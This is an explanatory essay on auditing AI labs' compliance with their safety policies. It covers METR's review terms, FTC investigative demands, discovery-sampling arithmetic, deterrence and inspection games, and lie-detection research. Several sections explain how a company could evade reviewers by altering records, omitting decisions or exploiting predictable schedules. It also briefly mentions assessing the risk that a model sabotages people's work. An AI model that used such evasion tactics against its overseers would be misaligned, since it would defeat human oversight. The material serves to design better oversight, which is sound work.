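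In 2025, Homewood and colleagues found only two companies that had committed to commissioning compliance reviews, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI had made a narrower commitment to outside audits of its security controls. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must have independent experts evaluate their models if they can find qualified ones, according to Brundage and colleagues, but testing a model is different from checking whether a lab kept its commitments.

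Companies have also promised little internal checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an updated version of the study that scored twelve frameworks, gave seven companies zero for involving internal auditors, who work for the company but are independent of the teams they check. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that measure, and no other company scored above 25%. A company with a zero may still have internal auditors that its framework doesn't mention. As of July 2026, independent audit was still among the recommendations in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

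### METR's terms of access

The best public record of how an outside review works is in METR's two 2026 reviews of Anthropic, each of which describes METR's process in an appendix. Both reviews assess Anthropic's arguments about risk. METR did not set out to check whether Anthropic had followed its policy.

The first review began on February 11, when Anthropic shared a draft report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), a small METR team could discuss the draft with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the document. The team saw five passages that Anthropic planned to redact and a draft of the company's internal review. It asked for more information on over two dozen points, some of which took several exchanges. METR sent its criticisms on February 25, Anthropic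 revised the report by March 3, and METR submitted its final text for Anthropic's approval a day later.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from that text, and METR reworded one minor point as a result. Anthropic could also veto publication. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the same terms applied to a second review, which ran from March 6 to April 27. Anthropic removed nothing from the second review.

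The veto did not stop METR from publishing serious criticism. In the second review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence, mainly a staff survey, was inadequate to show it. The veto still matters because a reviewer may soften a draft to avoid provoking one, and readers see only the reviews that the company allowed. The agreement limited this harm by letting METR say throughout that it was conducting a review, so people would have noticed if the result had never appeared. METR says it wants future agreements not to include general vetoes.

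Readers can also underestimate how much a reviewer found, because the company corrects its own report before publication. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its first review. METR published the earlier and later versions of each review, and recommended the original version of the second (METR, 2026). The originals are the better source for learning what outside reviewers catch.

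In both reviews, METR read what Anthropic sent, and it does not describe searching Anthropic's records itself. It sometimes withdrew or downgraded a criticism because of a private answer that readers cannot check. This is a reasonable way to test an argument, but a team could hide a skipped test just by leaving it out of the documents and answering questions carefully.

METR got better terms in a larger pilot the same spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with information about how it used and monitored those models. The companies decided which confidential details METR could publish, but none had the right to approve the public report.

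Instead, any company could leave the pilot without an announcement at any point before it approved its confidential material for publication. This is worse than Anthropic's veto in one respect, because outsiders would not know that anything was missing. Companies could also remove or anonymize details about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR openly acknowledges that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It says this also affected smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

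None of this pressure came from fees. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. A lab can still withdraw access from a reviewer it doesn't pay.

The pilot had some features of level 2, since METR looked at whole companies and at their unreleased models. But it assessed only one month, and the companies supplied the information about their own practices. None of METR's three reviews was designed to rule out deception by a company, so none of them attempted level 3 or 4. METR tentatively planned to repeat the pilot in late 2026.

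### Reviewers who can compel answers

Government investigators can demand evidence from a lab without its consent. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legal orders to produce evidence that may later support a lawsuit. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Twelve days later, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

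A company can't quietly withdraw from an investigation of this kind or veto its findings. If it refuses to comply, the commission can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Lying to federal investigators is also riskier than lying to an invited reviewer, because it may lead to prosecution rather than just the end of a contract.

Curi reported that outside AI organizations will also receive demands. If METR is among them, as the commission's earlier plans suggest, its notes and correspondence could become evidence, because a private nondisclosure agreement does not normally excuse anyone from complying with a legal demand. That would help investigators, but labs might respond by telling their invited reviewers less.

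The power to demand records also has limits. The commission's job here is to protect consumers, so it may have no authority over a broken internal rule that no customer heard about. It acted after incidents had become public, and an investigator who doesn't know that a test was skipped may not ask for the right file. The company's own lawyers also search for and select the documents, so a legal demand may not produce a full set. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. If the company is honest, an invited reviewer who can talk to engineers every day for a month may learn more than an investigator with 50 pages of demands.

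### An experiment on who chooses and pays

Illinois bars fees that depend on the result, but the lab will still hire its own auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the lab. Financial auditors have long been hired the same way, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings. But Homewood and colleagues point out that clients usually want an auditor with a good reputation, so auditors try to protect theirs.

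Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test how much the arrangement matters (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The state already required many plants to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution every year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

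The experiment ran for two years and included 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random, so that a plant could not choose a lenient auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee. Independent teams then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

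The researchers also took their own measurements at plants in the old system, so they could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from chimneys, when 59% actually did.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they were more truthful about the plants in the new one. That the same people behaved differently is strong evidence that the terms of the work changed their behavior.

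Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread among plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties now that the regulator received accurate reports.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment might have achieved little if nobody had repeated the measurements. The effect on pollution probably also depended on a regulator that could punish plants and sometimes did.

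### What could carry over to AI labs

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest several funding sources, including insurers, an industry levy and a pool run by a regulator, but recommend more research before choosing one. The sums are manageable. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 2 audit would cost $1 million or more. At that price, yearly audits of six labs would need at least $6 million a year.

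A fund would also solve a problem that comes from having so few labs. In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that an auditor's independence is in doubt if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor that worked only for six labs, each paying the same amount, would get almost 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary for AI. If the money came from a fund, no lab could threaten to withdraw its share.

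Random assignment is harder because it needs a pool of qualified reviewers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide evaluate the safety of advanced AI full-time at specialized organizations, and many experts in the field own shares in the labs. If three organizations are qualified to review a lab and one has a conflict of interest, the lab has an even chance of getting whichever of the other two it prefers. A regulator or an independent board could still choose the reviewer, which would stop the lab from rewarding a lenient one with another contract. But the lab would still control access for other research, and METR's experience suggests that this power is at least as important.

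Repeat measurements could work better at AI labs than they did in Gujarat. A saved checkpoint doesn't change from day to day as a chimney's output does, so a second team could rerun some of the first reviewer's tests on the same model, though results would still vary slightly at random between runs. Compliance reviews also cover events that can't be rerun, such as a committee meeting that approved a release. For those, a second team could only reread the records and interview the people again.

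A more basic limit of the experiment as a guide to concealment is that Gujarat's auditors could already get the facts. They could measure a plant's pollution with an instrument in its chimney, but under the old system many reported a different figure. Better terms made them willing to tell the truth. A reviewer at an AI lab may be completely honest and still not know that a test is missing, because the lab has hidden the omission. Changing who pays reviewers would make them more willing to report a gap, but they would need better access to find one.

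### Secrecy and cost

Homewood and colleagues list what a reviewer might leak, including security weaknesses, release schedules, training methods and, in the worst case, model weights. They cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at publicly traded companies between 2000 and 2020. The count covers all kinds of third parties, so it doesn't show that reviewers are especially dangerous, but each additional person with access adds some risk.

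Most of the proposed remedies come from banking, defense and corporate takeovers. The lab can vet reviewers as it vets new employees, keep sensitive papers in a guarded room, and record every file a reviewer opens. It can divide the work so that only a few reviewers see the most sensitive material, or have reviewers use company computers on company premises. Software can also let a reviewer test a model without copying it, while keeping the tests hidden from the lab. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried a version of this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

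Brundage and colleagues propose that if a lab refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. The auditor would report the refusal and count it against the lab. This would give the lab a reason to find a secure way to share a record, since withholding it would no longer lead to a clean report.

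Some of the remedies would also help a lab that had something to hide. A record of every file the reviewer opens protects secrets, but managers can also use it to see which subject has attracted the reviewer's attention. The lab could reduce this problem by keeping the record with its security staff and barring the managers under review from reading it.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that the upper levels cost several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost as much as California's maximum fine for one violation, and either amount is a tiny share of a large developer's revenue. The burden could be serious for a small developer because some audit costs are the same for companies of any size.

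A review also takes staff time on top of the fee. Engineers have to give interviews, lawyers check documents, and senior managers negotiate terms, often in the busy weeks before a release. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to coordinate the review and having an internal team go through the records first, so that the company can fix problems before the reviewers arrive. Both steps would save an honest lab time, but at a dishonest lab the coordinator could decide whom the reviewers meet, and the internal team would learn which records to change.

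## How many records must a reviewer check?

A large lab produces more test logs, approvals and messages than a small team could read, so even a reviewer with good access has to examine a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. The arithmetic is simple, and other fields have used it for decades. Sampling works well against carelessness but much less well against people who know that a reviewer is coming.

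### The basic formula

Auditors use discovery sampling when even one deviation would be worth investigating. They choose a sample large enough that it would probably include at least one deviation if deviations occurred at or above a chosen rate. They don't try to estimate how many deviations there are.

Suppose a share r of the records is deviant and the reviewer picks records at random. The chance that any one record is fine is 1 − r, and the chance that n records are all fine is (1 − r)^n. The reviewer wants this chance of missing everything to be no more than 1 − c, where c is the desired confidence:

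(1 − r)^n ≤ 1 − c

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) ≤ ln(1 − c). Since ln(1 − r) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − r)

For a 95% chance of finding at least one deviation when 5% of records contain one, the formula gives 58.4, so the reviewer must check 59 records. If 1% of records contain a deviation, the reviewer must check 299. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service uses the same formula, and its *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) rounds 299 to 300.

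| Deviation rate | Records for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For 95% confidence, the reviewer can divide 3 by the deviation rate to get the number of records to check. A sample of that size will contain three deviant records on average. Aslam, Popa and Rivest call this shortcut the Rule of Three in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*.

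The formula doesn't include the total number of records. If there are many thousands, a sample of 299 is enough to look for a 1% deviation rate. For this reason Aslam and colleagues, writing about election audits, criticize rules that fix a percentage, such as California's requirement to recount 1%. One percent of 100,000 records is 1,000, more than most reviews need, while 1% of 200 is only two.

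According to PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, a guide to contamination surveys from an American government laboratory, a clean sample shows only that at least a certain share of the whole is acceptable, with the chosen confidence. A reviewer who finds no deviations in 59 records can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the whole collection are deviant. In a collection of 10,000 records, almost 500 could still be deviant. The 95% is how often the method would find a deviation if 5% of the records were deviant, not the probability that the lab is honest.

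### Three deviations in 200 decisions

Suppose the invented lab made 200 release-gate decisions over several years, counting internal deployments and model updates as well as public launches. In three of them, someone knowingly let a model through without a required test. The reviewer has time to examine 40 of the 200 decisions.

The basic formula isn't quite right here. It treats every draw as if the reviewer put the last record back, so that the share of deviant records never changes. In a short list, each good record that the reviewer sets aside makes the next draw more likely to be deviant. The hypergeometric formula accounts for this. If N is the number of records and D the number of deviant ones, the chance of missing them all is the number of possible samples that contain only good records, divided by the number of all possible samples:

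C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

With three deviant decisions, the calculation can be done by hand. The reviewer leaves 160 of the 200 decisions unread, so the chance that the first deviant decision is unread is 160/200. If it is, the chance that the second is also unread is 159/199, and if both are, the chance for the third is 158/198. Multiplying these gives a 51% chance that all three are unread, so the reviewer has about a 49% chance of drawing at least one. The basic formula gives 45%.

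The difference matters more in a larger sample. For 95% confidence of drawing one of the three, the basic formula calls for 199 of the 200 decisions, when 126 are enough. Aslam and colleagues offer a version for a pocket calculator, which gives the same answer when rounded up:

n = (N − (D − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/D))

They proved that this never gives too small a sample. When they tested it on lists of up to 10,000 items, the sample was never more than one item too large.

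If the 40 decisions all look fine, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that no more than 12 of the 200 departed from policy, which is weak assurance for a lab's release decisions.

A reviewer must check more records if the person hiding departures keeps them to a minimum. Aslam and colleagues assume that a cheat will corrupt as few items as the goal requires. In an election, the margin of victory determines that number. To overturn a 1% margin in a county with 400 precincts, a cheat would have to alter at least 10 of them, assuming that the cheat would not risk changing more than a fifth of the votes in any one. A lab has no such minimum because a single dangerous release may be all that anyone wants to hide. The chance of finding a single departure is the share of decisions that the reviewer reads. A reviewer who read 40 out of 200 decisions at random would have a 20% chance of finding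 it, and would have to read 190 for a 95% chance.

### Records that look right

All these figures assume that a reviewer who opens a deviant record can see that it is deviant. Aslam et al. and PNNL both state this assumption. It is reasonable for an election, where officials can count the paper ballots again. At a lab, a deviant record may look compliant because someone changed the date in a results file or wrote an approval memo after the event.

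Suppose the recognition rate is 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Each deviant decision has a one-in-five chance of being sampled and, if sampled, a one-in-five chance of being recognized, so its chance of being detected is one in 25. The chance that all three go undetected is about 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96, or 88.5%. The reviewer's chance of detecting at least one falls from 49% to about 11.5%.

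Reading more records is a poor remedy. If the reviewer examined all 200 decisions at the same recognition rate, the chance of catching at least one departure would be 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%, no better than reading 40 unaltered records. The reviewer would do better to examine fewer records more thoroughly, for instance by comparing the tested file with the released file instead of reading a memo about them. If halving the sample to 20 freed enough time to raise the recognition rate to 80%, the chance of detection would rise to about 22%.

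The 11.5% figure also assumes that the reviewer's chance of spotting one altered record doesn't depend on whether they spotted the others. If one person altered all three in the same way, a reviewer who missed one alteration would probably miss the others too. In the extreme case, where the reviewer would recognize either all of the alterations or none, the chance of detection is about 10%.

### Decisions that aren't on the list

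If the lab leaves the three deviant decisions off the list it gives the reviewer, the reviewer can't find them even by reading all 197 that remain. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed an incident because of such an omission, which was apparently unintentional.

To test whether a sampling frame is complete, the reviewer needs a second list that other people keep for another purpose. For release decisions, this could be the engineers' log of when each model went live, the model names that customers can select, or records of when staff gained access to a new model. For each entry in the second list, the reviewer looks for a matching decision in the lab's list. Starting from the lab's list and checking that each model went live would confirm that the listed decisions were real, but it could not reveal a missing one.

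If the deployment log has 200 entries and the lab has supplied 197 decisions, matching the two lists by computer exposes all three gaps. Sometimes the lists use different names, so a person has to trace entries by hand. In that case the reviewer can use discovery sampling again, this time on the log. Tracing 59 entries gives a 95% chance of finding a gap if 5% of the entries have no matching decision.

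The second list helps only if the person hiding the departure couldn't edit it too. A policy team that controls the approval records may have no access to the deployment log, but a chief executive could probably get both changed. A model that staff used through some informal route might be missing from both.

A reviewer without a second list can still learn from the timing of gaps. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a method for detecting whether American local governments skip air-pollution monitoring when they expect the air to get worse. A reviewer at a lab could similarly check whether missing test logs cluster in the weeks before a launch. Accidental gaps should be spread more evenly, although a rushed team also loses more files by accident.

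The lab should hand over a complete list of the records before anyone knows which ones the reviewer will check, and the reviewer should then draw the sample with random numbers. If the lab supplies the list afterwards, or picks the sample itself, it can leave out records that show departures from policy.

### Following a hunch

An experienced reviewer will want to choose some records by risk as well as some at random. Decisions that look riskier include those made days before an announced launch, those with test scores just below a threshold, and those approved on condition that a team would finish the work later. The disadvantage of choosing by risk is that the lab's staff can guess which decisions will look suspicious.

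Suppose the reviewer opens the 20 most suspicious decisions and another 20 drawn at random from the remaining 180. If any of the three deviant decisions is in the suspicious group, the reviewer is certain to open it. If none is, the random half still has a 30% chance of including at least one. A fully random sample of 40 had a 49% chance. The mixed sample does better if the suspicious group is more likely to contain a deviant decision than 20 decisions picked at random, which would have a 27% chance.

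Someone hiding a deviant decision can push the hunch below that level by making the decision look routine. The random half protects against this because it can include any decision. Only the random half supports a statistical claim about the decisions nobody opened, so the reviewer should report the two halves' results separately. No single mix suits every review. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for sampling in financial audits, makes the necessary sample size depend on the auditor's objective and the efficiency of the sample's design.

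### When there are only a dozen releases

A lab may make only 12 major releases in a year. It is better to cover every release and sample the steps within each, because a reviewer who samples only a few releases could miss one that departed from safety policy.

Suppose one of 12 releases departed from policy. Each release has 40 recorded steps, including tests, safeguard checks and approvals, and the reviewer has time to read 120 records. Reading every step of three randomly chosen releases gives a 25% chance of including the deviant one. If the deviant release has four bad steps, reading 10 random steps from each of the 12 releases gives a 70% chance of finding at least one of them. If it has only one bad step, the chance is 25% with either method.

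Spreading the sample therefore has no downside in this example, and it helps a lot when a deviation leaves several traces, as it often will. The invented lab's wrong checkpoint could show up in the test log, the approval memo and the draft system card. Some steps are too important to sample, though. Checking that the tested file matches the released one takes only 12 comparisons a year, so the reviewer should make all of them.

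### How likely must detection be to deter?

We have so far assumed that the number of deviations is fixed. But people tempted to break a rule can estimate their chance of getting caught and decide whether to risk it.

Let g be what the hider gains if nobody finds out, L the loss if someone does, and p the chance of being caught. A hider who is caught loses the gain as well. The expected value of deviating is (1 − p)g − pL, and this is negative when

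p > g / (g + L)

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives an equivalent condition for a state deciding whether to cheat on an arms-control treaty. The more the state would gain from cheating relative to the punishment, the smaller its chance of escaping detection has to be to deter it.

Suppose the invented lab would gain $50 million by launching a month early without the required test. If the only loss is California's maximum fine of $1 million, the chance of being caught must exceed 50/51, or about 98%, to deter the lab. No realistic sample of records would bring the chance close to that. Other losses can matter far more than the fine, and the table shows the effect of some assumed amounts of lost business.

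| Loss if caught | Chance of being caught needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|
| $1 million fine alone | 98% |
| Fine plus $50 million in lost business | 50% |
| Fine plus $200 million | 20% |
| Fine plus $500 million | 9% |

If the reviewer has a 49% chance of drawing a decision that violated the policy, the lab would be deterred only if getting caught cost it at least $52 million. Altering the records lowers that chance to 11.5% and raises the required loss to about $383 million, so a lab that can hide evidence well has more reason to violate the policy in the first place.

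The condition is too lenient because a lab that launches early and is caught a year later may keep most of the money. Even if detection were certain, a $1 million fine would then leave the lab $49 million ahead. A penalty that takes away the gain, such as withdrawing the model, would deter the lab more than a somewhat larger fine.

But individual people make these decisions, and their gains and losses differ from the company's. Suppose a manager expects a $200,000 bonus for an early launch and would lose $2 million in future earnings if caught. A chance of about 9% of being caught is enough to make deviating a losing choice for the manager, even though it might still benefit the company. But if the manager expects to be fired for delaying the launch, the gain from deviating includes keeping the job, so deterring the manager requires a higher chance of being caught.

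In these calculations, p is the probability that a reviewer draws the record, recognizes the problem and reports it, and that someone then imposes the loss. Deterrence depends on what the hider believes p to be, so a weak review that staff think is thorough may deter concealment until they learn how it operates.

### Why unpredictability helps

Inspection games are models of the contest between an inspector and someone who may break the rules. Research on them began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to auditing and environmental monitoring, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002).

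Avenhaus explains the main idea with train tickets. If inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay and the checks would be a waste of money. If they then stopped checking, passengers would stop paying, and it would be worth checking again. Either side could exploit a fixed plan by the other, so in equilibrium both act at random. Inspectors check a passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, they check one trip in 20, and a passenger gains nothing on average by not paying.

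The result depends on passengers being unable to tell which trips the inspectors will check. In Munich, the actual fares and fines roughly fitted the model. The city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that the shortfall arose partly because habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before they could check anyone.

An inspector can benefit from announcing part of its plan. When Avenhaus adds false alarms to the arms-control model, the inspector can get the state to comply all the time by always verifying and credibly announcing in advance how sensitive the test will be. It can't do this if it decides privately whether to verify. A reviewer of AI labs could likewise publish how many decisions it will examine each year and how strictly, but keep secret which ones. Avenhaus also notes that inspectors should put the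 most effort where there is most to gain from cheating, which for a lab probably means its most commercially important launches.

### What happened when people knew the schedule

The best evidence on predictable checks comes from air pollution monitoring. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many monitoring sites measure particle pollution on only one day in six and published the calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to examine air quality on the other five days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013.

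Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. This average gap is small because most places had little reason to cheat most of the time. The gap was more than 7% after a month in which a county's readings exceeded the annual legal limit, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit.

Zou made several comparisons to rule out other explanations. There was no gap around sites that measured pollution every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 sites closed, the gap around them disappeared, although the official calendar continued. It's hard to explain this pattern by anything except the monitoring. Zou also found that local authorities were about 10% more likely to issue a public pollution warning on a monitored day, so the governments that faced penalties seem to have played some part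 in the gap.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that, at sites scheduled to run one day in three, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on days when the monitors were off. Zou had found no significant gap at sites on that schedule, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even sites that were supposed to run every day had about 4% more pollution when they were offline, which raises the possibility that some agencies switched them off when they expected bad air. The office stressed that its results didn't show malicious behavior at any particular site. It recommended restricting access to the schedule and using other pollution measurements to screen for suspicious sites, and the EPA agreed to both.

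The satellite studies compare schedules that already existed, but researchers in Chile could assign the schedules themselves. The government bans sales of hake, a heavily overfished species, every September. For *Slippery Fish* (2019), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries agency to randomize inspections across 106 groups of market vendors in 2015. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a predictable schedule, such as the same weekday mornings, and 44 on an unpredictable one. The other 23 received no inspections under the program. A vendor caught selling hake faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Meanwhile, mystery shoppers tried to buy the fish.

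Unpredictable inspections cut the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points relative to groups without inspections. With predictable inspections, the share was 6 points lower, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The unpredictable schedule cost the agency about 10% more.

Vendors also learned how to get around the inspectors. Some hid the fish in coolers. Others put it on ice and claimed to have bought it in August, before the ban, because inspectors were lenient about frozen fish. The share of hake sellers who passed it off as frozen rose from 1.5% at the start of September to 71% in the last week. Hiding was about three and a half times as common where visits were both frequent and predictable as under the other inspection schedules. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that frequent inspections backfired by giving vendors more chances to learn. The evidence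 for this is weaker than the evidence on predictability. Weekly visits reduced hake sales by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by 7, but that difference could be due to chance.

A trial in Danish hospitals found no benefit from unannounced inspections. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 12 hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and expected the inspection just before it, but the inspectors visited the unannounced group about three months early. They made more than 16,000 measurements across 113 indicators. Hospitals in both groups complied about 96% of the time, and the difference of 0.6 percentage points was not statistically significant.

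This result deserves less weight than the trial's careful design might suggest. The organizers had agreed not to publish the hospitals' results or let them affect accreditation, so managers who knew the date had little reason to prepare. The trial also couldn't rule out a difference of 2.5 points, which would mean that surprise visits found well over 50% more problems. Ehlers and colleagues mention an earlier Australian pilot in which short notice seemed likely to make more organizations fail. An AI lab under legal investigation has more at stake than the Danish hospitals did, so the pollution and fish studies are probably better guides.

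In a review of past release decisions, the choice of records matters more than the date of the visit, because the decisions have already been made. The reviewer can still surprise the lab by asking for particular files at short notice, before anyone has time to rewrite them. The Chilean vendors learned quickly, which is also a reason to change the questions from year to year. If the reviewer always asks for the approval memo and never for the test log, staff will soon learn that only the memo has to look right.

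Unannounced inspections lose some of their value once staff notice that the inspectors have arrived. American hospitals don't know in advance when accreditation inspectors will come, but staff know when they are there. Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. At major teaching hospitals, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) found that the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% during inspection weeks. Staff apparently worked more carefully while someone was watching. A reviewer who sits in on a lab's release meeting may likewise see an unusually good one, and should compare it with records of meetings held before anyone knew about the review.

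## What do interviews reveal when staff have something to hide?

An altered approval memo may look exactly like a genuine one, but at least one person knows it was altered. A reviewer can try to reach that person by interviewing staff. Reviewers are poor at judging from someone's manner whether they are lying, but they do better when they already have a fact from another source to compare with the answer.

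### How well people spot lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people, without training or equipment, judged whether strangers were lying. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would normally give 50%. They recognized 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, partly because people tend to believe what they hear.

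At these rates, a reviewer's suspicions are almost useless. If 10 of 100 employees lie in their interviews, an average reviewer would suspect about five of the liars and 35 of the honest employees. About 12% of the suspects would be liars, compared with 10% if the reviewer chose employees at random.

Lies were slightly harder to spot when people had time to prepare them, as staff would before a scheduled review. People with a reason to want to be believed also came across as less honest, so a nervous employee may be doubted even when telling the truth. Judges did about as well with a written transcript as with video and sound, and worst with silent video.

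Professional experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) analyzed 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people. Confidence didn't predict accuracy either, so a reviewer's strong feeling that someone lied is not evidence that they did.

### Experienced auditors

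Auditors might do better than police officers because they know what a company's accounts should look like. Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, tested 31 auditors who averaged 24 years in the profession. Each auditor studied four companies' financial statements and excerpts from calls in which the chief executive answered analysts' questions. The companies came from a set of ten, five of which had later corrected their accounts in circumstances that pointed to fraud, such as a regulator's investigation. The auditors knew that half the set was fraudulent.

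Without further guidance, the auditors were right about 83% of the honest companies but only 43% of the fraudulent ones, which was no better than chance. Hobson and colleagues argue that auditors learn to avoid false alarms. An auditor who raises a suspicion has to do extra work, may annoy the client and rarely gets rewarded. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back to an AI lab has similar reasons to accept a smooth answer.

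The researchers told some of the auditors that people tend to feel uncomfortable when they say something they know is untrue. These auditors correctly judged 70% of the fraudulent companies and 72% of the honest ones. The drop from 83% on honest companies could be due to chance.

This result probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers chose eight of the ten excerpts so that executives at the fraudulent companies showed more of this discomfort in their voices than those at the honest ones. Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois that the advice works only for people with enough experience. The auditors in this experiment also couldn't ask questions. In earlier experiments by Lee and Welker, which Hobson and colleagues cite, business students played the client in mock audit interviews. Neither experienced nor inexperienced auditors did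 better than chance, and training didn't make senior accountants more accurate.

### Comparing answers with evidence

Other methods focus on what people say. Criterion-based content analysis, one of the most widely used, scores a statement for features that are supposed to mark real memories, such as specific details and admissions of forgetting. Brennen and Magnussen (2022) write in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* that, even on an optimistic estimate of the method's accuracy, interviewers who set the bar to catch 95% of lies also label 75% of true statements as lies. Even then, if they limit those false alarms to 1%, they catch fewer than 9% of lies.

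Brennen and Magnussen consider the strategic use of evidence far more promising than the other methods. The interviewer obtains reliable information beforehand, asks for an open-ended account without mentioning that information, and then reveals it late and gradually. If the interviewer opens with the evidence, a liar can make up a story that fits it. Truthful people mostly say what happened, while liars tend to avoid or deny incriminating facts that they think the interviewer doesn't know.

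The psychologist Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested the method with 82 police trainees, who each interviewed a mock suspect. Trainees who had learned the method judged 85.4% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the others. Liars interviewed by the first group contradicted the evidence more often, which gave those trainees a better basis for their judgments.

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, a set of four meta-analyses covering 52 studies and about 4,370 participants, found that liars contradicted the evidence more than truth-tellers did, by an average of 1.38 standard deviations. If there were equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers, and both groups' scores followed a bell curve, the best cutoff would classify about 75% of people correctly, which is far better than 54%.

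In the same work, liars were about as consistent as truth-tellers when they told their story more than once (a difference of 0.05 standard deviations). A reviewer therefore gains little by asking the same question in two interviews and looking for changes.

The evidence on timing is thinner. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021), by Oleszkiewicz and Watson, found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than when they revealed it at the start. Brennen and Magnussen cite two meta-analyses with effects of 1.06 and 1.72 standard deviations, which are large for psychology. But they count only 16 effect sizes in this research, and Oleszkiewicz and Watson warn that the smaller studies may have inflated some of the results, as often happens when small studies with disappointing results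 go unpublished.

Most of the experiments also use staged crimes. A typical participant steals something because a researcher told them to, lies about it soon afterwards and risks very little. The interviewer's evidence is correct because the researchers created it. At a lab, the head of testing may have had weeks to prepare with a lawyer, and the reviewer's evidence may be wrong. Innocent participants also contradicted the evidence in these studies, so Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt.

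### When was the final evaluation finished?

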